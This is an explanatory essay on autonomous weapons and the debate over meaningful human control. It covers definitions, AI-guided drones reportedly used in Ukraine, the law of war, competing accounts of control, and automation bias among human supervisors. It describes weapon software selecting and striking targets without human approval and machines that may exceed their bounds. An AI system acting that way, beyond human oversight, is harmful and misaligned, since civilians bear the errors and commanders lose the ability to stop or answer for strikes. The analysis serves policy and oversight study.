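# Human control of autonomous weapons and its long-term effects on armies and societies

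## What autonomous weapons are and where they are used

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, such as by shooting at it or flying into it. The term covers guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship and small drones that search the ground with a camera. Some interpretations also include land mines. Many governments, lawyers and campaigners want a rule requiring people to keep control of these weapons. Others reply that the existing law of war is enough, or that machines may eventually strike more carefully than people do.

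After launch, an autonomous weapon triggers a strike when its sensor readings match a "target profile", according to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The profile is the set of readings taken to indicate a target, such as the heat of an engine or the outline of a tank from above. If the readings do not match, the weapon does not use force, according to *Targeting people* (2023), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning against such weapons. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, which object the weapon will strike, or when and where.

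*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, contrasts autonomous weapons with ordinary targeting. An artillery officer who enters coordinates decides where and when force will be applied. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, but the place and time of the strike depend on what the sensors detect. In the organisation's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, Richard Moyes described how people turn a concept into a pattern of data, which the machine then compares with data from the world. Errors can enter at either stage. An anti-vehicle mine is one of the crudest examples, because its designers have turned "tank" into "anything above a certain weight", which also includes a loaded farm lorry.

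The US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, contains nearly the same definition. A UN expert group in Geneva settled on similar wording in September 2026. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) had urged governments not to weaken it. Some governments have used much narrower definitions. France, for example, has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude almost every weapon now in service.

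### One attack, from activation to impact

Suppose a unit wants to destroy military fuel trucks behind enemy lines. A remote pilot flies a drone to the area and watches its video feed. The pilot notices a truck, judges that it belongs to the army and not to a farmer, decides to attack, and steers the drone until it hits the truck. The pilot can turn the drone away at any point before impact. This arrangement is called having a "human in the loop" because a person must approve each attack.

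With a supervised autonomous weapon, a commander sets the area and the target profile and switches the weapon on. When the sensors register a match, the weapon attacks without anyone's approval. An operator at a screen, known as the human "on the loop", can still stop the attack if the radio link holds and there is enough time.

With an unsupervised weapon, the commander makes the same choices before launch, but afterwards nobody receives video or can send a command, so the human is out of the loop. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch set out these three degrees of control in a 2012 report, and people in the debate have used them since.

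| Step | Remotely piloted drone (in the loop) | Supervised weapon (on the loop) | Unsupervised weapon (out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the type of target and the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Launch or switch on | Person | Person | Person |
| Search for and identify objects | Person, by video | Weapon | Weapon |
| Select the object to strike | Person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Approve the attack | Person | Nobody | Nobody |
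| Steer or aim until impact | Person, sometimes software | Weapon | Weapon |
| Call the attack off | Person | Person, if there is time | Nobody |

Supervised and unsupervised weapons are both autonomous under the definition above, because being able to veto an attack is different from approving it. The ICRC has long treated the veto as a minimum. In a paper for the Geneva talks, it asked for supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and added that even a well-designed chance to intervene is "no panacea" (ICRC, 2019).

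People keep the top two rows of the table in every case, and the legal scholar Sari (2026) builds on this in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He argues that armies select targets in stages, starting with a large pool of candidates and narrowing it by operational and legal criteria, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate the selection. If he is right, how much of the selection is left to the machine depends largely on how far people have narrowed the pool before launch. A weapon that searches for "vehicles" over a town for a day leaves much more to the machine than one that searches for radar signals over open sea for ten minutes. Competing definitions of human control differ on how many of these steps a person must keep, and in what form.

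### Autonomy and AI are different properties

A weapon's autonomy depends on which steps it performs without a person. Those steps can be automated with artificial intelligence or with an old-fashioned sensor. A land mine reacts to pressure and a radar-seeking missile to a radio signal, and neither needs machine learning. The Turkish broadcaster A News also noted, in an explainer on the Geneva talks, that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI and that not every military drone is an autonomous weapon.

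AI widens the range of things a profile can describe and makes the result harder to predict. A developer can train software on thousands of images until it recognises a "military truck" or a "person", which no pressure plate could do. The software derives its own rules from those images, so nobody can fully foresee how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman described a drone with such software as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does. In a March brief, the ICRC (2026) singled out machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. Users cannot predict or explain what such a weapon will do, and the ICRC thinks this may make it indiscriminate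 by nature.

Armies can also use AI for targeting without using autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists it separately from autonomous weapons. The targeting programs that the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza are decision-support systems because a person approves the strikes, though it is unclear how meaningful that approval is under pressure.

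Weapons with some of these properties have existed for decades. Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx detect incoming missiles by radar and fire on them faster than a crew could react. Radar-seeking loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy circle an area until they detect a radar's emissions, then dive into the source. Drones with "last-mile" guidance lock onto a target a pilot has chosen and steer themselves into it even after losing their radio link.

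The guns and the Harpy are autonomous weapons. The last-mile drone is not, because a person has selected the target. The ICRC accepts that ship-defence systems are autonomous weapons already in service, and notes that they generally operate in controlled settings against clearly defined military objects. That is probably why they caused so little controversy. An incoming missile is distinctive, and few civilians are near it.

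### Battlefield use in 2025 and 2026

Most of what is publicly known about autonomous weapons comes from Ukraine, where jamming explains much of their use. Both armies disrupt radio signals along the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. One remedy is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. Another is to put the guidance on board, so that there is no control link to jam or to give away the position of the pilot, who has become a prime target.

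Last-mile guidance is now routine on both sides. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, published by Censor.NET, gives no starting figure, so the scale of use is unclear. It also describes a trial of drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six manufacturers passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. The ministry insisted that a human decides whether to use the technology. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150. The firm claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times.

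There is less evidence for drones that choose their own targets. In 2025 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that a fully autonomous system did not exist yet, though "we have partly implemented it in some devices" (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Developers told the BBC they were wary of removing people altogether, because software might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one in the same uniform.

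A year later Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, went further, telling the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that picks targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said it had been tested in strikes on occupied Crimea and was not yet in mass production. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he is also an advocate of robotic warfare who named this weapon among the technologies he might work on next, and he gave no details that an outsider could check.

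In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones had cut their communications, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware quoted him in *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* as saying of this mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." He is the only source for the story, and he works in the industry that makes these drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such systems, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

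In the best-documented case, a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others on 6 July 2026, heading for a petrol station. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and forensic experts interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said that its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, but its software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

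The evidence for this account varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them transmitted radio signals. That rules out a pilot, but it would also be true of a drone flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, consumer minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. However, a last-mile drone can carry the same computer, camera and airframe. The code is the decisive evidence. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, but Ukraine is the only party to the war that has reported reading the code. Times reporters saw the module in two other wrecks, but *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Russian exile outlet Meduza, notes that the Times article does not show the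 wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

Even if every detail is accurate, this is a borderline case. People chose the petrol station and software chose the tank, so someone who regards the station as the target could argue that a human selected it. The drone still counts as autonomous under the functional definition, because software determined what it would hit by matching the camera image to a target profile.

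According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence has also described two Russian drone models, the V2U and the MS001, that carry the same Nvidia hardware, and says the V2U selects targets on board. Stop Killer Robots declared in its August 2026 statement, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield". That seems right for tests, but the public record up to the autumn of 2026 does not establish that drones that choose their own targets are in regular use. One expert interviewed by UNN that September thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons.

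Outside Ukraine, there is more development of autonomous weapons than documented use. In September 2026, the US Air Force received its first two uncrewed jets for experiments alongside crewed fighters, and it calls them semi-autonomous. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones in January, but nobody has independently verified the claim. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020, and analysts still do not know whether a person was controlling it.

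The uncertainty persists partly because a drone with no data link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log. Mako argues that this makes violations harder for outsiders to verify and easier for governments to deny. A last-mile drone differs from one that picks its own target in its software and in whether a person made the final choice. Investigators can usually learn this only from wreckage, if the memory survives and they can read it. Most of the people who do know have an interest in how the weapons are described. Ukraine gains from publicising Russian autonomy and stressing its own restraint, and developers gain customers from bold claims.

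### The law of war and the start of the debate

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Most of the discussion concerns three of its duties. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to reduce civilian harm, such as checking what the target is, choosing a less destructive weapon, and calling off the attack when the facts change.

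In its March 2026 brief, the ICRC argues that all three duties depend on human judgement about a specific context, and that people cannot hand this judgement over to a machine. By definition, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, or when, and so has to judge the harm to bystanders without knowing who will be there.

Not every unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon results from that difficulty. If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is correct, people had trained the software to attack propane tanks at petrol stations, which are ordinarily civilian objects. The first wrong would then be that instruction, and a pilot who carried it out by hand would also have done wrong.

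Governments discuss new rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support. The treaty still had no protocol on autonomous weapons when its review conference closed in November 2026.

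The debate about autonomous weapons began before the drone war in Ukraine. In 2007 the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned in the British press that armies were moving towards robots that decide whom to kill, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in his article "Killer Robots" who could fairly be held responsible for crimes such robots commit. Both helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, in 2009. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 and called for a ban before such weapons reached the battlefield. The CCW held its first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014, and in 2016 its members set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has continued the talks since.

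## What the requirement of human control asks for

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine on drones described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the system assessed the principles of the law of war correctly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and concluded that the minister's promise needed more detail. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, however independent the weapon is, so in the loosest sense every weapon is under human control.

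The group called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three components. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, the mission's aim, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

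The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack can cover several objects, such as every tank in a column, so Article 36 does not demand a separate decision for each explosion. But it holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely harm. The paper gives no way to tell where one attack ends and the next begins. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

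People soon began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying what was to be controlled. In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using it for control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. These are different demands. A navy that can switch its guns on and off controls the weapon system, but not necessarily each attack the guns make.

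In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for the April 2016 expert talks in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced the demand for human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and the second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates, without understanding what is going on, does not supply that control. From these they derived four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Armies have to build these in before a war, through design and training, as well as during and after it. "Timely" may mean within picoseconds, and the intervention may come from another system.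 No person can act that fast, so on this account people exercise part of their control through engineering.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armies already use without controversy. The two worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A definition that outlaws such weapons, they argued, will not win governments over and will not show what is new about autonomy. They went through infantry assaults, air combat, bombing, naval warfare and missile defence, looking for what people contribute in each, and arrived at three components:

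1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and armies have trained the operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre give an example of someone who fires weapons without being in control. The person sits in a room and presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea at what. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on machine readings, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as being in control, because the pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the situation,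 and judges whether the shot is lawful.

Horowitz and Scharre argued against a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014. That standard required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. They replied that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling, and that commanders have lacked a full view of the target since at least the catapult. They therefore accept "fire and forget" weapons, provided trained users understand how the weapon behaves and where it fails.

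Their method has the drawback of using present practice as the standard. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far present practice should shape future expectations. The control that a crew has over a ship-defence gun may be adequate at sea but not in a town.

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguished two views of the requirement's purpose. One treats human control as a means of complying with existing law, so nothing more would be required of a future weapon that obeyed distinction and proportionality perfectly. The other treats human control as a principle in its own right, so using even that weapon without it would be wrong. They did not choose between these views, but said that any definition must deal with three worries: that nobody will answer for mistakes, that machines will make moral judgements that belong to people, and that a malfunctioning weapon may attack many wrong targets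 before anyone stops it.

### Grades of supervision

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who had warned about autonomous weapons in 2007, drew on the psychology of how people supervise machines. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he adapted a scale from that research and judged each level.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
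| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable only if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though it keeps a person in the loop to approve every attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Even at level 2 he distrusts lists that rank the targets, since a hurried operator will tend to choose the one at the top. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in time, which he thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

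His conditions for meaningful control follow from this. When starting a specific attack, a commander should be fully aware of the target area and able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned. The commander should take an active mental part in the attack and have time to think about the nature of the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may do to others. There must also be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

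Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's levels of human control almost unchanged but did not choose one level for every weapon. They proposed if-then rules that determine which level the law should require from the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they added a default. Because people are unsure how autonomous weapons will behave, the higher levels apply unless states agree internationally that a lower one is enough for a particular weapon and use. For example, states could agree to a lower level for a ship's gun but keep the higher levels for a swarm over a city.

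The exceptions address a weakness of the ladder, which records who does what at the moment of attack but leaves out everything people decided earlier. It therefore puts a brief radar search over open sea and a day-long hunt for vehicles over a town both on level 5.

### Limits set beforehand and approval of each strike

In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC urged governments to set limits on autonomy in weapons, and since 2021 it has specified what those limits should cover. It says users should restrict the type of target, how long the weapon is active, the area it searches and the number of times it may strike. They should also keep the weapon away from places where civilians are present, and supervise it so that they can switch it off in time. In its paper on target profiles, Article 36 similarly calls for legal duties to control the time, duration and location of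 each use.

Suppose, for example, that a weapon's software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for an army truck, and that thirty civilian lorries an hour use the road below. In ten minutes about five pass, and the chance of a wrong match is roughly one in twenty. In six hours 180 pass, and the commander should expect nearly two wrong matches. Adding a second, similar road to the search area doubles the expected number. A cap of one strike means the weapon can hit at most one wrong lorry, even though the software's error rate stays the same. With figures like these, a commander can weigh the likely civilian harm before launch, as proportionality requires. The estimate will be wrong if the error rate is wrong, for example because the tests took place in summer and the attack takes place in snow.

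When a person must approve each strike, the human decision comes just before the strike instead of before launch. The approver can see the specific target and may notice, for example, that a school bus is overtaking the targeted truck. This requires a working radio link, a clear enough picture and time to look. Limits set before launch need no link, which is a large advantage under heavy jamming, but the information behind them becomes increasingly outdated after launch.

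The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) addresses this difficulty by proposing that autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. A tank that is a military object when the weapon is launched will almost certainly still be one when the weapon finds it. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target while they are aboard but becomes a protected object again once they get off, though its outline stays the same.

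By contrast, a soldier can stop being a lawful target in a second, by surrendering or collapsing wounded. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of violating the law, and it wants a ban on weapons whose target profile represents a person.

The requirement that operators be able to switch the weapon off is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the signal has to travel over the communications link that jamming cuts. A timer that disarms the weapon after ten minutes is a partial substitute. It limits the damage, but it doesn't let operators stop the weapon early if they learn that the enemy has just surrendered.

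### Tracking and tracing

Both methods leave open what makes a person's influence on a machine amount to control. A general can cause a weapon to act without controlling what it does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need across the street but cannot bring herself to go out does not meet the first condition, and a brainwashed person does not meet the second. The paper adapts both conditions to weapons by treating a weapon and its software as part of the process by which people act.

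They call responsiveness "tracking". A system is under meaningful human control only if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. They adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. If children were at the target, the system must detect them, and if there were none, it must not report any. If the children's presence gave the commander a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire.

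A good record does not settle these questions. The paper cites software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. Researchers then found that it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves stood in it. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting program trained on enemy tanks that happened to stand under clouds could fail in the same way despite an excellent score in testing.

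Ownership becomes "tracing", which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects, but need not be present at the strike. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible for the crash, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

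Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers know the software's weaknesses but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the software. Control is missing because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

The two philosophers used the theory to judge an earlier dispute about the timing of the human decision. Peter Asaro had held that a person must take a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. Mark Roorda had replied that NATO's targeting procedures are enough, because a commander who follows them will release a weapon only where it behaves as intended. The two philosophers agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that commanders can in practice judge everything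 the procedures would require, such as how the weapon will behave in that particular area and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They conclude that a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, as most battlefields are, is not under meaningful human control.

Whether a weapon meets the tracking condition depends heavily on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon tracks the relevant reasons, which are the commander's wicked ones, and that the commander is clearly to blame. So a weapon can be under human control in their sense and still be used to commit war crimes. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, include the ability to act lawfully in their definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept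 that people who agree on the condition may disagree on whether a given weapon meets it, because that depends on which norms the weapon is supposed to follow.

### Control spread over an organisation

Armies seldom work the way much of this discussion imagines, with one person facing one weapon. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's 2019 argument that control is distributed across a targeting cycle rather than located at the trigger. A planned air strike, one of the cases in Horowitz and Scharre, illustrates this. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders select and authorise the target. The pilot flies the mission, sensor pods locate the target and a computer guides the bomb. The pilot has no say in choosing the target and may see it only through the sensors, yet this could be the most carefully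 considered strike of the campaign.

If Ekelhof is right, asking whether a human pressed the button is often the wrong question. Taking people out of the last step matters less when planners have done the earlier steps thoroughly, which fits Sari's account of how armies narrow a pool of targets in stages. By the same logic, a person at the last step adds little when the earlier work was careless. Spreading control over twenty people risks weakening it, because each may trust that someone else has checked. Horowitz and Scharre say that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly, and that each person answers for their own part. The tracing condition is more demanding, because at least one person must both understand the machine and be aware that they are responsible for it.

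Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would go further and replace the word "control" with "command". They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders fix in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care. They tie it instead to mission command, the command philosophy of most Western armies. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the method and the desired end state, and sets the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines. They argue that constant oversight depends on radio links that an enemy will attack, and that it sacrifices the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems.

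Their own comparison of mission command with what machines can do weakens the case. Mutual trust, which they count among its central principles, does not apply to machines. Shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts, and they note that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its task or exceed its bounds in complex surroundings. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant can question an order, refuse it, or stand trial for carrying it out.

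The criticism of "control" is also aimed at a strict version of it. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions with a capacity to intervene. That definition fits Sharkey's position reasonably well, but Horowitz and Scharre never required anyone to be able to recall a weapon. Limits on time, place and target work without a radio link. "Command" adds permission for the machine to use initiative within such limits, and the comparison with human subordinates is weakest on this point.

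### Whether "meaningful" is too vague to bind anyone

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle a problem but leaves it to depend on what "meaningful" means. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. The British episode of 2013 illustrates the criticism, since the government could promise human control in parliament while its doctrine kept open the option of an aircraft that fires on its own sensors. If a treaty used a term this loosely, every party could sign it without changing anything.

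Defenders answer that the law of war already relies on such words. Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, yet nobody has ever stated how many deaths would be justified by destroying a bridge. Article 36 observed that no one can explain the point at which harm becomes excessive, and that the rule works because people keep making, debating and refining the judgement. Civil courts apply "reasonable care" in the same way. Roff and Moyes regard the adjective mainly as a sign that governments still have to agree on the content. A commentary from the European Society of International Law, *Filling the Empty Box*, defends the term's "constructive ambiguity" because it lets diplomats discuss how much control people need without first agreeing on the boundary between automation and autonomy.

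The reply shows that a vague standard can bind, but not that "meaningful human control" does. "Excessive" has been clarified by decades of military manuals, training and argument, and everyone recognises some cases as excessive, such as levelling an apartment block to kill one sniper. "Meaningful human control" has little practice of that kind behind it. The Geneva drafts up to 2026 instead use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but this mostly moves the uncertainty from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate". Whether either phrase has a core of clear cases depends on whether people who define it differently still agree about particular weapons.

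### Five cases

Five cases show the differences. In the first, a warship's crew switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and a sailor can switch it off. In the second, a unit launches a munition that circles a set area for a set time, dives into any radar that matches its target profile, and cannot be recalled. In the third, a pilot picks out a military vehicle and locks a drone onto it, then the link fails and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. In the fourth, a commander releases a swarm that searches a wide area for six hours and attacks armed people without further approval. In the fifth, an officer receives a list of targets from a computer and approves each strike within seconds.

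| Account | Ship-defence gun | Radar-seeking munition | Drone finishing a pilot's attack | Swarm hunting armed people | Strike approved in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the crew limits time and place | Depends on how narrow the search is | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes if the user can judge at launch that the attack is lawful | Passes | Very probably fails | Depends on what the officer knows |
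| Sharkey | Fails (level 4) | Fails (level 5) | Level 1, but fails once nobody can abort | Fails (level 5) | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes with a crew that understands it | Depends on whether civilians may be nearby | Passes, if the pilot understands the guidance | Fails | Fails if the approval is a reflex |
| ICRC limits | Passes | Right kind of target, but lacks an off switch | Limits do not apply | Fails | Limits do not apply |
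| Hepworth and colleagues (command) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Open | Open |

Some of these verdicts appear in the sources. Sharkey grades the levels, Horowitz and Scharre discuss defensive guns and homing missiles, and the ICRC names missiles and military radars as suitable targets. The others follow from applying each definition to the case, and a defender of the account might contest them.

The accounts come closest to agreeing in their objections to the swarm. By Article 36's standard, it carries out many attacks, each of which needs fresh consideration. By Horowitz and Scharre's, the commander could hardly know at launch whether a strike five hours later would be lawful. The philosophers reject the swarm because it attacks unsupervised and cannot respond to the moral features of its surroundings, and the ICRC rejects it because it targets people. Only the command proposal could allow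 it, and only if the machines could really carry out a commander's intent, which the proposal gives reasons to doubt.

There is nearly as much agreement in favour of the drone that finishes a pilot's attack, because a person looked at the target vehicle and chose it moments before the impact. The exception is Sharkey's requirement of a quick way to abort, which, taken literally, would also rule out an ordinary artillery shell.

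His guidelines are also the only ones that the ship's gun would fail, because they make no exception for weapons that fire only at missiles. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this type and note that these systems have raised few legal questions in decades of service. A rule that strictly followed his levels would ban them, which no navy is likely to accept. This is a strong argument for the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow.

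The strike approved in seconds is the only one of the five cases in which software selects the target and a person approves the particular strike. A human is formally in the loop, yet the case does worse under most of these accounts than the gun, which fires with no approval at all. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions. Horowitz and Scharre are more lenient, since a fighter pilot also has only seconds. They ask whether the officer knows enough to judge the target or is merely waiting for a light to come on. The ICRC's limits do not apply, because a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon, so only the ordinary duties of the law of war govern it. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover it either.

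The accounts use different terms, but they all require more than a person's presence. Under each, someone must understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do where it is going, and that person must make a real decision to use it there. A human being must also answer for the outcome.

These accounts disagree about the radar-seeking munition and the hurried approval for different reasons. With the munition, the question is whether a careful decision before launch can replace the ability to stop an attack later. Horowitz and Scharre say it can, Sharkey says it cannot, and the ICRC wants both. With the hurried approval, everyone can agree that the officer has the power to say no, but they differ on, or leave unsettled, how much time and knowledge the officer needs before that power counts as control.

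## Whether human supervisors keep control in combat

An officer who can refuse a strike has formal authority over it, but how much control the officer has in practice depends on how people behave when they supervise fast, mostly reliable machines. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, were examining this decades before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons. They have described several ways in which an alert, well-meaning supervisor can still miss a machine's mistake.

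### How supervision breaks down

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. These errors can become more common when machines are more reliable. A 2016 review cited in the paper found that people made significantly more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct proposals has learned that checking is usually wasted effort, and so gives the next one less attention. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's sound advice, algorithm aversion.

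People who only monitor a machine also lose situational awareness, the understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who tracks aircraft by hand already knows where each one came from when something odd happens, while a monitor has to work this out after the alarm. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he quotes a general who described the monitor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He writes that monitors notice abnormal situations later and take longer to resume control, and that their basic skills fade.

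Supervisors often have less than a minute to decide. Against a short-range missile, an air-defence crew may have less than ten seconds to read how the system has classified the target, look for anything that contradicts it, recall the rules and decide. Hardly anyone can investigate in that time, so the outcome depends mostly on what the crew has learned to do when in doubt.

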